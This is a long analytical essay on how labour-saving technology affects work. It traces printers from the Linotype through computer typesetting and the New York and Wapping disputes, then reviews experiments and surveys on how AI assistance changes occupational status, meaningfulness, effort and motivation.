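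Linotypes came at a worse time in Melbourne. The Old Treasury Building, a museum there, reports that *The Age* cut its compositors from 120 to 44 when the machines arrived during the depression of the 1890s. The American recovery did not help everyone. Older men who had spent their lives setting plain text and could not reach the required speed moved to small towns without machines or left printing.

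Barnett's account also stops early. In 1916, Doughtery's *The Evolution of the Printing Industry* warned that newer Linotypes, which could switch quickly between typefaces, threatened compositors who laid out advertisements and had thought themselves safe from the "iron man". Doughtery was writing for a radical union newspaper that had little reason to praise the ITU's success, but the point about the technology is plausible.

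### Union power or useful skill

Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, credited the printers' success to the strength of their union. One of his organisers said that without it, typists would have been running the machines. Barnett disagreed. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up, and non-union offices, which were free to hire anyone, also hired printers. An operator needed to know nearly everything a hand compositor knew, except where each letter lay in the tray, and had to apply it faster. Barnett thought the union's real achievement was winning its members the chance to show they were worth their wages.

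This fits Autor and Thompson's theory well. The machine took over the finger work and left the part that required training, so pay per hour rose. But Barnett's evidence about women is weaker than he thought. Women made up about 15 per cent of American printers and compositors in 1900 but only 5 per cent of machine operators in 1904. He took this as a sign that employers had no use for cheaper labour on the Linotype. The figures would look the same if union men had kept women off the machines, and the anthropologist Eve Hochwald argues in *Cold Type* (1988) that they did. The London compositors had already shown that a union could decide which machines were worth buying.

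Both explanations are probably partly right. The union could keep the jobs easily because its members were good at them, and an employer who broke with it would have gained little.

### Why the strategy failed the second time

In the 1950s, New York newspapers still set type on Linotypes. Local 6 of the ITU controlled their composing rooms so thoroughly that even the foremen were members, according to Freeman's *Working-Class New York*. Publishers wanted to run the machines from punched paper tape prepared elsewhere, and later to replace hot metal with "cold type". With cold type, a computer works out the line breaks, a photographic machine produces the text on paper or film, and someone pastes the columns onto a page.

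In December 1962 the printers voted 2,003 to 47 to strike. They had first made 48 demands, which the publishers estimated would cost $98 a week for each man. The printers came down to $38, while the publishers offered $9.20. These figures come from a chronology in the Daily News, one of the newspapers involved. The strike hit four papers, five others closed, and New York went 114 days without most of its daily newspapers. The settlement strictly limited the use of typesetting tape, banned layoffs resulting from it, and gave the printers a share of the savings.

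Historians differ on who won. Freeman presents the settlement as one of several in which New York unions protected their members. Scott Sherman, interviewed by WNYC Studios, says that the printers "won the strike, but they lost the war", because they had conceded the publishers' right to bring in computers. In return, the union gained control over how quickly computers were introduced, which was worth much more to a printer of 50 than to a boy hoping to enter the trade.

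By 1974 that control was slipping. When printers at the *Daily News* slowed down their work, managers published the paper without them and locked them out for 18 days. Local 6 then signed an eleven-year contract with the *News* and the *New York Times*. The contract guaranteed lifetime jobs to all 1,800 printers at the two papers, including substitutes, and gave $2,500 to those who retired early. In exchange, the publishers could automate as they pleased, reassign printers regardless of seniority and leave vacancies unfilled. The printers also gave up the right to strike, even in support of other unions, according to Hochwald. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press*.

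The union again insisted on retraining every printer in all the new processes, just as its locals had once rented Linotypes for practice. This time the approach failed, partly because the new keyboard had the same layout as an office typewriter, so millions of people could already use it. The computer also held much of the knowledge that a Linotype operator had needed. In a 1981 interview in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, Helen Zalph, a printer at the *Daily News*, said printers no longer had to know typefaces or type sizes because "the computer knows it".

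Above all, computer typesetting eliminated the job of retyping copy. With the Linotype, someone had to retype what the journalist had written, and the union could insist that a printer do it. Once journalists and the clerks who took classified advertisements by telephone worked on terminals connected to the typesetting computer, their own typing set the type. Printers had no new machine to claim, since the terminals were on the desks of other workers.

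Enforcement also became almost impossible. In the old composing room, Zalph said, printers chased out anyone from another trade who touched a piece of metal type. A reporter who corrected a story on a screen two floors away was doing printers' work under the contract, but no printer could see it happen. Much typesetting later left the industry when desktop printers brought it "onto office workers' desks" (Neuschatz, 2017, *As the Ink Fades*).

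Unlike the Linotype, which arrived slowly while newspapers were growing, computers arrived quickly while readership and advertising were falling. Cheaper typesetting therefore did not create enough new work to absorb the printers.

AI could resemble either the Linotype or computer typesetting. Where only a trained translator can tell whether a machine's draft is good enough, translators are in the position of the Linotype operator, and a union or professional body has bargaining power. Translators are closer to the printers of 1974 where clients can get usable text directly from the machine.

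### Paid for life, with little to do

Cold type removed much of the skill from printing. Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, analysed data on the American printing industry from 1931 to 1978 and found that skill levels had declined, largely because firms had moved to more capital-intensive methods. They attributed the shift to falling profit margins after the Second World War. A study of one industry over time cannot rule out other causes that changed in the same years, but the finding agrees with what printers reported.

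Printers' earnings did not have to fall as their skills lost value. *Accounting for Labor's Share* (Kalleberg, Wallace and Raffalovich, 1984) found that stronger unions raised workers' share of the industry's income between 1946 and 1978. In an extreme case, the 1974 contract kept printers on full pay, with cost-of-living increases, after most of their skill had lost its market value. This supports Weeden's view that closure can protect pay, though here it protected only existing members.

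In *Printers Face Automation* (1980), the sociologists Theresa Rogers and Nathalie Friedman compared printers under the guarantee who retired early with those who stayed. Hochwald then went into the composing rooms and interviewed 35 printers, mostly between 1980 and 1982. Their average age was 62, and 18 of them could already have retired. Working paid about twice as much as a pension, but she notes that money was not the only reason to stay.

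The printers were less nostalgic about their craft than Hochwald, who had read Braverman, had expected. They missed using their old skills, but they were also proud of having mastered the new equipment. Insecurity troubled them most. They worried about what would happen when the contract ran out, although the foreman and the shop steward kept telling them that the guarantee would outlast it.

There was also far too little work. Some men took turns clocking in and going home, and colleagues clocked them out at the end of the shift. Conversation in the composing room, once about union politics and the news, now often turned into petty quarrels. Hochwald watched one printer return from sick leave to find another man in his place at the paste-up table. The argument ended with a shout of "Why don't you retire and go to a home?" The room was at last clean, quiet and cool, though one printer pointed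 out that the air conditioning was for the machines.

Hochwald concludes that idleness was a sharper break with the past than the loss of skill. Zalph put more weight on the craft, writing that automation had "largely destroyed" printers' pride in it and that the new cubicles had cut them off from one another. Yet she also called the contract "kind of a miracle". The two accounts may differ because of who was speaking. Printers who could not bear the new work had a cash incentive to leave before Hochwald arrived, so her interviews probably understate the loss. Neither source measures how the same people felt before the change.

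The guarantee gave these printers unusual security but little discretion, and almost nobody needed the work they did. Freeman nevertheless calls it a "magnificent accomplishment" that a generation of printers and dockworkers could live out their lives with security and personal dignity while their occupations nearly vanished. That judgement is reasonable given what happens to workers when a factory closes, but the guarantee did not make the printers' work meaningful.

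### Craft pride and the exclusion of women

Cynthia Cockburn interviewed compositors at London newspapers for *Brothers* (1983), while the papers were moving from hot metal to computers. Many of the men disliked the new keyboard because it looked like a typist's. They had thought of typesetting as heavy, dirty work for men, and now they sat at a desk doing work they associated with women in offices. Experienced Linotype operators also had to learn a different layout, on which an ordinary typist could type faster than they could.

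Cockburn separates three meanings of skill: what a worker can do, what the job requires, and what a group of workers can get others to recognise as skilled. The last depends partly on keeping other people out. In Edinburgh, where employers had hired many women compositors at lower wages, the men's union won an agreement in 1910 that employers would stop recruiting women. Male compositors could then point to the absence of women as proof that women were unsuited to the job.

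When Hochwald asked New York printers why there were so few women, they gave similar explanations, saying that the type was too heavy or the hours too late, or they spoke proudly of the union's equal-pay rule. Only three women worked as newspaper printers there at the time. One had applied for Linotype jobs by letter, signing with an initial, but employers hung up when they telephoned and heard her voice. Newspapers hired her as a proofreader, the usual job for women, who often sat apart from the men behind a glass wall.

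So part of what the men lost in the 1970s was a distinction that they and their unions had created. Jiang's results suggest that an occupation loses prestige when people come to associate it with women, and typesetting passed to typists at the same time as it passed to computers. We therefore cannot tell from the printers' history how far each change lowered the standing of typesetting.

Hochwald thinks the same self-image later harmed the union. In 1981 the ITU rejected a merger with the Newspaper Guild, which represented journalists and clerks, about half of them women. The Guild had gained many of the new computer jobs. But Hochwald also reports that a single vice-president's veto defeated the merger, so the rejection is weak evidence of what ordinary members thought. The printers then turned down the Teamsters, a union of truck drivers who were nearly all men. The ITU had 103,000 active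 members in 1960 and fewer than 50,000 when it joined the Communications Workers in the mid-1980s, according to Bolshevik Tendency's *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020), a far-left account that blames the union's leaders for accepting job guarantees.

### The same computers under other agreements

The Linotype shows that a machine can take over the central task of a craft without ruining the people who practise it. But the history of one trade is not enough to estimate how often that happens. Evidence from New York alone also cannot separate the computer's effect on the printers from that of their contract. Comparison with other countries helps, because newspapers there installed similar equipment on different terms.

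After strikes and lockouts in early 1978, the West German printers' union and employers signed a national agreement on computerised text systems. It gave skilled printers first claim for eight years on much of the work of entering and laying out text on the new systems, and those who moved to other tasks kept their pay for a period. The agreement was closer to the ITU's Linotype policy than to the New York contract, since it reserved work as well as income. Its weakness was that other people could also use the keyboards, and the eight-year limit suggests that both sides knew this.

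Scandinavian printers tried to change the technology itself through the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981 as a collaboration between the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and computer scientists in Sweden and Denmark. Most newspaper systems came from suppliers who wanted to reduce the need for skilled staff, but the project's researchers looked for tools that would let skilled typographers do better work. Early on, they had no computer that could display a newspaper page properly, so they built mock-ups out of plywood and paper. The printers acted out their job with the mock-ups and could point out what was wrong with a design long before anyone had programmed it.

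The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested some of UTOPIA's results, but the commercial system that came out of the project did not sell widely. Cheap desktop publishing arrived in 1985 and let anyone with a personal computer lay out pages. UTOPIA influenced how software designers work with users. It is good evidence that a tool can use a craft's knowledge instead of replacing it, but it did not show that such a tool can compete with a cheaper one that needs less skill.

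In London, Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, reached no deal with its printers. It had secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping, in the east of the city, where journalists could enter their own text and members of the electricians' union would run the equipment. In January 1986 about 5,500 printers and other production workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them. It moved *The Times*, *The Sun* and its two Sunday papers to Wapping almost overnight. Pickets stayed outside for a year, but the unions faced heavy financial penalties and new laws against solidarity action. The strikers ended the dispute in February 1987 and received compensation, but they did not get their jobs back.

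Typesetting disappeared as a newspaper trade under all of these arrangements, so the computer probably made that outcome very hard to avoid. The typesetters themselves fared very differently. A printer at the *New York Times* could draw full pay until he chose to retire, while a man with the same training at the London *Times* lost his job in a single week. Timing explains part of the difference. In 1974 a New York publisher could get a paper out without printers for a few weeks, but still wanted their consent to automate. By 1986 Murdoch had a working plant that did not need them.

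## Experiments on AI, status and the meaning of work

An experiment can isolate the effect of AI by giving people versions of a task or job that differ only in the part AI plays. The printers' history offers no such comparison, so it cannot show how much of the change the machines alone caused. The jobs in experiments are usually imaginary, though, and the tasks seldom last more than an hour or two.

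### The standing of an occupation

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Work*, asked 62 Chinese university students in 2025 to rate the social status of jobs from 1 to 10. In the first of two studies, each student imagined the job they were most likely to take and rated 16 versions of it, which combined a 50 or 5 per cent chance of dismissal within a year, a large or small department, a senior or junior position, and high or low personal ability.

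Seniority raised the rating by 1.31 points, and ability raised it by 1.00. The chance of dismissal had no detectable effect on status, but it made the students feel more threatened, by 1.63 points on a seven-point scale. When the students divided the threat among four possible sources, they attributed about 21 per cent to AI and somewhat more to each of the others.

Liu and colleagues use the dismissal rate as a proxy for technological threat, which is questionable because employers dismiss people for many reasons and 34 of the 62 students had imagined becoming teachers. Seniority and ability describe a person within an occupation, so their effects are not evidence about the occupation's prestige. The study suggests that students don't look down on a job just because it is insecure.

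The second study varied the level of AI involvement directly. The same students rated ten occupations, plus the one they had chosen, first with no AI involvement and then, in random order, with 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Five of the occupations were "non-routine" (financial analysts, lawyers, schoolteachers, AI technicians and translators) and five were "routine" (clerks, bank tellers, salespeople, mail sorters and tour guides).

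The status of non-routine occupations fell as AI involvement grew, while that of routine occupations rose slightly at first and fell only at 75 per cent AI involvement. The paper's abstract describes an inverted U, a rise followed by a fall, but in non-routine work only the pay and education that students expected followed this pattern. They thought professionals with a little help from AI would earn more, but did not give them higher status. This is notable because prestige usually follows pay and education.

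It is unclear how early the fall begins. In the main analysis, the drop at 25 per cent involvement was 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance, but the drop was significant in the follow-up comparisons. Both analyses show a fall once involvement reaches 50 per cent. Even at 75 per cent, students still ranked the non-routine occupations above the routine ones, which had started about two and a half points lower.

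Liu and colleagues put the change across all their measures at about 15 per cent and call it relatively small. If that figure applies to status, an occupation rated 8 would lose 1.2 points. That would be a large change by the standards of prestige research, equivalent to about 13 points on the 0 to 100 scale of the American surveys and nearly twice what bank tellers lost between 1964 and 1989.

But the study is a poor guide to the size of any real change. Each student rated the same job four times with the AI percentage on the screen, which made it easy to guess what the researchers were looking for. The averages describe one small group's view of a few occupations, though they look precise because the 62 students produced more than 2,700 ratings. The statistical model allowed for differences between students but not between occupations, so a steep fall for translators alone could look like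 a fall for non-routine work generally. The students also expected to earn 1.7 times what Chinese graduates typically earn six months after leaving university.

"50 per cent AI involvement" also doesn't specify which half of the work AI does, and in Autor and Thompson's theory that determines whether an occupation gains or loses. A better test would specify the tasks and show each rater only one version of each job, much as the British survey used separate samples for prestige and social value.

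### The standing of the person who uses AI

An individual can lose respect even if the occupation does not. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 participants, on how people judge colleagues who use AI. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans in advance.

*Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, the researchers' 2024 poster, describes the first three experiments. In one, people expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it elsewhere. In another, people who read about employees who got help from AI did judge them that way. In the third, a hiring task in which participants had a real stake in choosing well, those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

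*Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that people judged AI users more harshly than those who turned to a colleague or to other software, so needing help does not explain the penalty. But according to PsyPost, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, and participants thought AI users were a slightly better fit for it. Frequent users of AI were also less likely to consider other users lazy.

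Most of these participants judged people from short descriptions, and they might have assumed that the AI users' work was worse. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* by giving reviewers identical computer code. Reviewers who believed that an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. This recalls Cockburn's observation about the London printers that skill is partly what a group can get others to recognise as skilled.

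AI labels also lower ratings of the work itself. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, Abel and Johnson had 654 Americans read the same short story, labelled as written by either ChatGPT or a human. Readers found the story less authentic and creative when it was labelled as ChatGPT's, but they were willing to pay just as much to read the ending. Disapproval in a survey therefore does not always affect what people do, although it did affect non-users' hiring decisions in Reif and colleagues' experiment.

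The experiments compare workers who use AI with workers who don't, so these penalties don't show that a whole occupation loses prestige. The comparison no longer applies once everyone uses AI. Nikolova and colleagues cite an estimate that 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in early 2026. As more people use it, fewer non-users remain to make the harshest judgements. None of the experiments tested whether suspicion instead spreads to the whole occupation, as it might if clients assume that every translator starts from a machine draft.

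### Approving a draft or deciding what it says

A worker who checks what AI has written and one who writes with its help may produce similar text, but they have done different jobs. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, compared three ways of dividing creative work. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of these arrangements:

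| Arrangement | Idea and outline | Draft and editing | Similarity of the group's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | AI | AI | 0.78 |
| Own outline | Student | AI | 0.71 |
| Shared throughout | Both | Both | 0.74 |

The last column shows how similar in meaning the stories in each group were, with 1 as the maximum. Stories written without AI scored 0.65. In the first two arrangements, the AI drafted and edited, and the student could only accept or reject its text.

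Approving was worse than the alternatives and saved no extra time. Four people rated every story from 1 to 7. Between the two days, ratings of the approval group's stories changed by 0.43 points less favourably than those of the group that shared the work. They also changed by 0.27 points less favourably than those of the own-outline group, but that difference could have been chance. Students with the strongest first stories did worse under approval than under the other arrangements.

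The approval group was also less satisfied. Its rating of the writing process's flexibility fell from 5.10 without AI to 4.31 with it, and the other two groups showed no comparable decline. However, the differences between groups in how much their ratings changed were not statistically significant, which weakens this evidence.

Students also wrote short reflections on the experience, and a language model coded 270 of them for themes such as pride. Students in the approval group expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". After a correction for testing ten themes, the difference in partnership remained statistically significant, but the difference in pride fell just short.

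AI also wrote the drafts for students in the own-outline group, yet their reflections showed no less pride than those of students who had shared all the work. In this experiment, then, deciding what the story would be about mattered more to the students than writing the first draft.

That conclusion may not apply to other crafts. A novelist can decide the plot and leave the sentences to a machine, but a translator starts with the plot already written. Nearly all of a translator's decisions are about wording, so a machine draft takes over the part of the job that corresponds to a novelist's outline. This would explain why post-editing felt lifeless to Čermoch even though he could still change every line.

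The approval arrangement was also unusually strict, since the researchers told students not to contribute any ideas. Few employers would forbid workers from contributing, though an agency that pays by the minute for checking may leave them no time to do so. Hosanagar and Ahn describe this result as a cautionary case. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably write better stories. That might remove the loss of quality, but there is less reason to expect it to make students prouder of work they had only approved.

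Experiments with imagined jobs give similar results. Nikolova and colleagues describe three by Zhang and Amos, with between 157 and 379 American participants each. People read about artists who worked alone, who wrote prompts for an AI or who corrected its output. They judged both kinds of work with AI less meaningful than working alone, mainly because it seemed to offer less autonomy and less use of skill. In a study by Sadeghian and colleagues, imagined work with AI seemed more meaningful when people took part in the decisions and stayed accountable for them.

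*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared doing a task with AI and by hand. Among 408 participants, AI made the work feel less meaningful and reduced their sense of owning it, but less so among people who were highly satisfied with their jobs. Perhaps a single task matters less to someone who finds plenty of meaning elsewhere in the job.

The same pattern appears outside experiments, in a Middlesex University study of 1,923 people in Canada and the United States, reported in The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026). Those who challenged the AI's output or added their own research felt more confident and had a stronger sense of authorship than those who accepted the output unchanged. This result is harder to interpret than an experimental one, because people who are already confident may be more willing to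 challenge the AI.

Professionals may themselves choose to work with AI in a less satisfying way. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with professional illustrators, reported in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*. With AI, the illustrators quickly produced a decent picture, but further effort improved it much less than usual. Many stopped early and accepted a worse final picture to save time. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but an illustrator who always stops early seldom does the difficult finishing work, which is plausibly the source of much of their pride in the craft.

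### When only the label changes

Hosanagar and Ahn changed what people did, while Nikolova and colleagues kept the work identical and changed only what people believed about it. In nationally representative surveys, they told 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people about a campaign to get people to drink more water. Participants rated three slogans for the campaign. Half believed a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half believed AI software had.

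All participants said how meaningful they found the task, on a seven-point scale, before and after rating the slogans. With both countries combined, the AI label reduced perceived meaning by 0.087 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The effect was not statistically significant in either country alone. Doing the task had a larger effect, reducing perceived meaning by 0.47 points among Dutch participants who believed that a human had written the slogans.

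The label had a clearer effect on effort. At the end, participants could suggest their own slogan, and about 26 per cent did. The AI label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the effect came from the Netherlands, where the share fell by more than 4 points. It fell by less than 1 point in the United States, but the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

This comes close to the test that Gans's model needs, but the results fit the model only in part. In the model, work loses meaning when AI is a good substitute for the person doing it. Participants, however, thought the slogans less creative and less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. They should therefore have seen more need for human suggestions, but they offered fewer. Some may have felt that campaign organisers who gave the creative work to software did not care much about human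 ideas.

Abel and Johnson found the opposite effect on effort. Participants who read the story labelled as ChatGPT's then typed about 19 per cent more words in a transcription task than those who thought a person had written it. However, only people who had agreed to work to read the ending did the typing, so the groups may have differed in more than the label. Copying text is also different from offering an idea. Together, the two experiments leave it uncertain whether an AI label makes people try less hard.

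### Going back to work without AI

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments with 3,562 participants that tested whether the effects of AI help continue after the help ends. The tasks included writing Facebook posts, brainstorming and drafting emails, according to the researchers' summary, *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (American Association for Physician Leadership). Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a different one alone, while others had no help with either, according to Fortune (2025).

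ChatGPT improved the first piece of work, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. People who had just used it also became less interested and more bored when they had to work without it. According to a version of the researchers' summary reposted by Low (2025), intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, fell by 11 per cent and boredom rose by 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are also the parts that make it stimulating.

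That explanation fits the blogger who missed working through textbooks, but the experiments are also consistent with a simple contrast effect. Working alone may feel more tedious than usual right after using AI, even if people have lost no deeper motivation. The participants' sense of control rose when they returned to working alone, so regaining control was not enough to make the work interesting. In many jobs, workers also have AI available for the next task.

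Over a longer period, people may also lose skill, or never acquire it. *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* (Xinran Chen, 2026) followed 168 Chinese undergraduates for eight weeks as they wrote essays in English. Two classes worked without AI, and two could use ChatGPT for anything, including whole arguments. The other two could ask it for questions, outline options and criticism, but not finished paragraphs, and had to explain how they used each suggestion.

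While AI was available, the classes with unrestricted use got the highest marks. In the final essay, which everyone wrote alone, the classes with restricted use outscored them by 0.27 points for writing quality and 0.35 for higher-order thinking, on a five-point scale. These results were at or just short of the usual threshold for significance, and with only two classes in each condition, one unusually good class could account for much of the difference. The rule about explaining each suggestion may have mattered more than the limits on what AI could write.

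Chen measured skill rather than meaning, but the two are probably connected over a career. Students who let AI construct their arguments gave up little they already had. If they later become translators or lawyers, they might find it easier to approve AI's work because they never learned to enjoy doing such work themselves. They could then be more content than today's professionals in the same jobs but have less of a craft to identify with.

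### What people would give up for a safer occupation

*How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?* (Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2024) measures how much people mind automation by what they would pay to avoid it. In autumn 2023, 5,952 Swiss residents aged 25 to 60 each imagined having a 40-year-old son or daughter and chose seven times between two careers for that child. The careers differed in salary (75,000 to 130,000 Swiss francs), education, seniority and automation risk. This risk was the probability that technology could completely replace the occupation within ten years, and it was 30, 45 or 60 per cent.

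This kind of survey, called a discrete-choice experiment, does not ask people to name a price. The researchers infer it from their choices. In the simpler of two statistical models, a 10-point reduction in risk made a career more attractive by 0.532 units, and an extra 10,000 francs a year by 0.325 units. The implied price of the reduction is therefore:

0.532 ÷ 0.325 × 10,000 ≈ 16,400 francs a year

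That is almost 19 per cent of the median Swiss salary. A second model, which allows preferences to differ between people, gives about 15,300 francs. A top management position was worth about 1,300 to 1,500 francs a year, so these respondents would give up roughly ten times as much for a modest gain in safety as for the most senior rank. However, seniority is only one source of standing, and some people may dislike managing.

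The price seems too high to reflect lost earnings alone. Suppose that replacement comes after five years and the child, by then 45, earns nothing more before retiring at 65. Lowering the risk by 10 points then saves, on average, a tenth of 20 years' pay, or about 176,000 francs at the median salary. If the remaining risk is 40 per cent, the child will work for 17 years on average, so giving up 15,300 francs a year costs more than that, about 260,000 francs.

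The difference could reflect dread of unemployment, or the value of keeping an occupation and the identity that goes with it. It could also mean that people do not weigh probabilities precisely. Someone who sees "30%" beside "60%" may pick the safer career, especially when both the salary and the child who would earn it are hypothetical. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

The 15,300-franc estimate also excludes much of automation's effect on the meaning of work. The researchers told respondents to assume that the child would be equally satisfied in every career, because people in a trial discussion had treated job satisfaction as so important that they might have ignored everything else. The estimate therefore reflects how much respondents valued avoiding replacement, but not how much they would value avoiding a job that AI has made dull. The trial discussion suggests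 that this second amount could be large.

People aged 50 or over would give up about 2,100 francs more for safety than those under 35, and people without higher education about 2,000 francs more than those with it. Yet respondents of all kinds would pay about 2,400 francs more to protect a child with a university degree than to protect one with an apprenticeship certificate. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest that more years of study would go to waste if a machine replaced the graduate.

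Cattaneo and colleagues give some reason to take such answers seriously. They cite a study of call-centre workers in which preferences from a choice experiment closely matched those from a field experiment, and evidence that young people in Switzerland turned away from apprenticeships involving cognitive tasks and strong language skills after ChatGPT appeared. This supports the claim that the fear affects real decisions, but not the exact price.

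### From an hour to a career

Across the experiments, AI's effect on workers depends heavily on how much they still decide. AI did the drafting for two of Hosanagar and Ahn's groups, and the group that had not chosen its own stories felt less pride. The experiments with imagined jobs suggest the same pattern. People found work only slightly less meaningful when they believed AI had done an earlier part of it, which left their own task unchanged. Results on effort are conflicting. The only experiment here on occupational status used 62 students, so the evidence on prestige is much weaker than the evidence on how people experience a task.

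A single session may exaggerate these effects, because people get used to things. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 444 professionals did realistic writing tasks. Access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the increase had disappeared two weeks later. Unpleasant effects could fade as quickly. People who hate approving AI's work can also leave, as some printers did, while participants in an experiment have little reason to quit early.

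Short tasks could also understate the harm. Most participants had no professional identity tied to writing slogans or short stories, and none had spent twenty years learning to do it. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by Nikolova and colleagues, says the study does not show that AI will make work less meaningful overall, but suggests that small effects could add up if workers see AI output often. An effect of 0.07 standard deviations might matter if it accumulated over thousands of tasks, but it might equally well stay the same size each time or disappear.

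The experiments also leave out the employer's response. Hosanagar and Ahn gave every student the same course credit, however long the story took. In a job, the employer may respond to faster work by raising the quota or cutting the pay rate, as the translation agency did. A worker's unhappiness after such a change comes partly from AI and partly from the new terms.

A longer experiment could separate the two. An agency could randomly assign its translators for six months either to correct machine drafts or to translate first and then compare their version with the machine's. It would pay everyone the same hourly rate and allow enough time for both methods. Researchers could then measure how meaningful the translators found the work, how skilled they were and how many resigned. They could also ask clients how much they respected the translator, without telling them which method was used.

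## Surveys of workers on meaning, identity and losing work

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed during the Depression. The villagers had more time to read but borrowed fewer library books than before. Jahoda later developed a theory of what they had lost besides their wages.

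### What work supplies besides pay

People take jobs mainly to earn money, which Jahoda called the manifest function of employment. She thought jobs also had five latent functions, benefits that nobody designed them to provide. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, a study based on a large German survey, lists them:

- a time structure for the day, the week and the year
- regular contact with people outside the family
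- a part in some purpose larger than one's own
- status and identity
- activity that one cannot simply skip

Jahoda wrote that unemployed people do not enjoy their leisure and "lose their self-respect and their sense of time". *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, a 2023 meta-analysis of tests of her theory, explains that people lose time structure because they are used to timetables set by schools and employers from early childhood, and few learn to make their own.

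The pooled studies broadly support Jahoda. Unemployed people report fewer of these benefits than employed people, and those who report fewer tend to have poorer mental health. But a depressed person may lose a job more easily, see fewer friends and describe their life more bleakly, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the harm comes from losing work.

*Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, comes closer to showing cause. It uses a German survey that interviews the same people every year to follow people who were unemployed just before they retired. Their satisfaction with life rose substantially when they became pensioners, even though their daily lives changed little because they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job showed no comparable rise.

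Retirement gives an unemployed person no new timetable, colleagues or shared purpose, so status and identity are the most likely explanation for the rise. Once unemployed people retire, others no longer expect them to look for work. But retirement also ends job applications and visits to the employment office, and that relief may explain part of the rise.

In Marienthal, most of the village was unemployed at the same time, and people still lost heart. This is a reason to doubt that unemployment would hurt less when AI has put so many people out of work that nobody expects them to find any, even if expectations cause much of the harm.

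In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work from those of income through a field experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some people paid work, gave others the same amount in cash without work, and compared both with a control group. Work improved psychological well-being much more than cash alone did, and 66 per cent of those who had worked were willing to continue temporarily without pay.

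Because the researchers assigned work at random, differences in who wanted it cannot explain the result. However, the refugees had little else to do, and people with other activities and money to spend on them would probably gain less from working. The work was also simple, so its value did not come from using a skill.

Jahoda's list also leaves out skill. A worker can lose a craft but keep a job that provides all five latent functions, so the list explains the harm of unemployment better than the harm of deskilling. The New York printers with lifetime job guarantees were somewhere between unemployment and deskilling. They kept their hours and colleagues but had little to do and hardly any shared purpose.

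### Robots in European workplaces

*Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of what automation does to people who keep their jobs. It combines the answers of about 26,000 workers in 20 European countries, surveyed in 2010, 2015 or 2021, with figures on industrial robots in 14 industries. Where companies had added more robots, workers found their jobs less meaningful and had less say over the order, method and speed of their tasks.

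Between 2005 and 2020, the number of robots per worker rose by an average of 389 per cent, and Nikolova and colleagues calculate that this reduced the meaningfulness of the typical worker's job by 3.5 per cent. With a rise of that size, an industry that had 10 robots per 10,000 workers in 2005 would have had about 49 in 2020. The 3.5 per cent is harder to interpret because it depends on the researchers' choice of scale, which has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On a scale with an average of 100 and the same standard deviation, the same loss would be 1.75 per cent.

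The loss is 1.75 points, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A worker who started at the median in how meaningful they found their job would drop to about the 43rd percentile.

Even this is probably too large. The researchers estimated that doubling robotization lowers meaningfulness by 0.9 per cent, and they extended this in a straight line:

0.009 × 389 ≈ 3.5 per cent

But their statistical model measures robots on a scale that behaves much like a logarithm, where going from 10 robots to 20 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40. On that scale, their estimate of 0.447 points per unit gives:

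0.447 × ln(4.89) ≈ 0.71 points, or 1.4 per cent

The median worker would then drop only to the 47th percentile. The 389 per cent figure also does not match the model's measure, because it describes growth in the total number of robots, while the model uses the number added over four years.

It is also uncertain whether robots caused the loss, because companies may buy robots for jobs that were already dull. To reduce this problem, Nikolova and colleagues predicted robot adoption in each country's industries from the number of robots the same industry had added in the other countries. Local troubles in, say, Spanish car plants would not affect that number. They also adjusted for country, year, occupation and education, but their main equation does not adjust for lasting differences between industries. If factory work everywhere feels less meaningful than teaching, and factories everywhere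 buy more robots than schools do, some of that difference would appear as an effect of robots. Average meaningfulness within each industry changed only modestly over the period, even as the number of robots multiplied.

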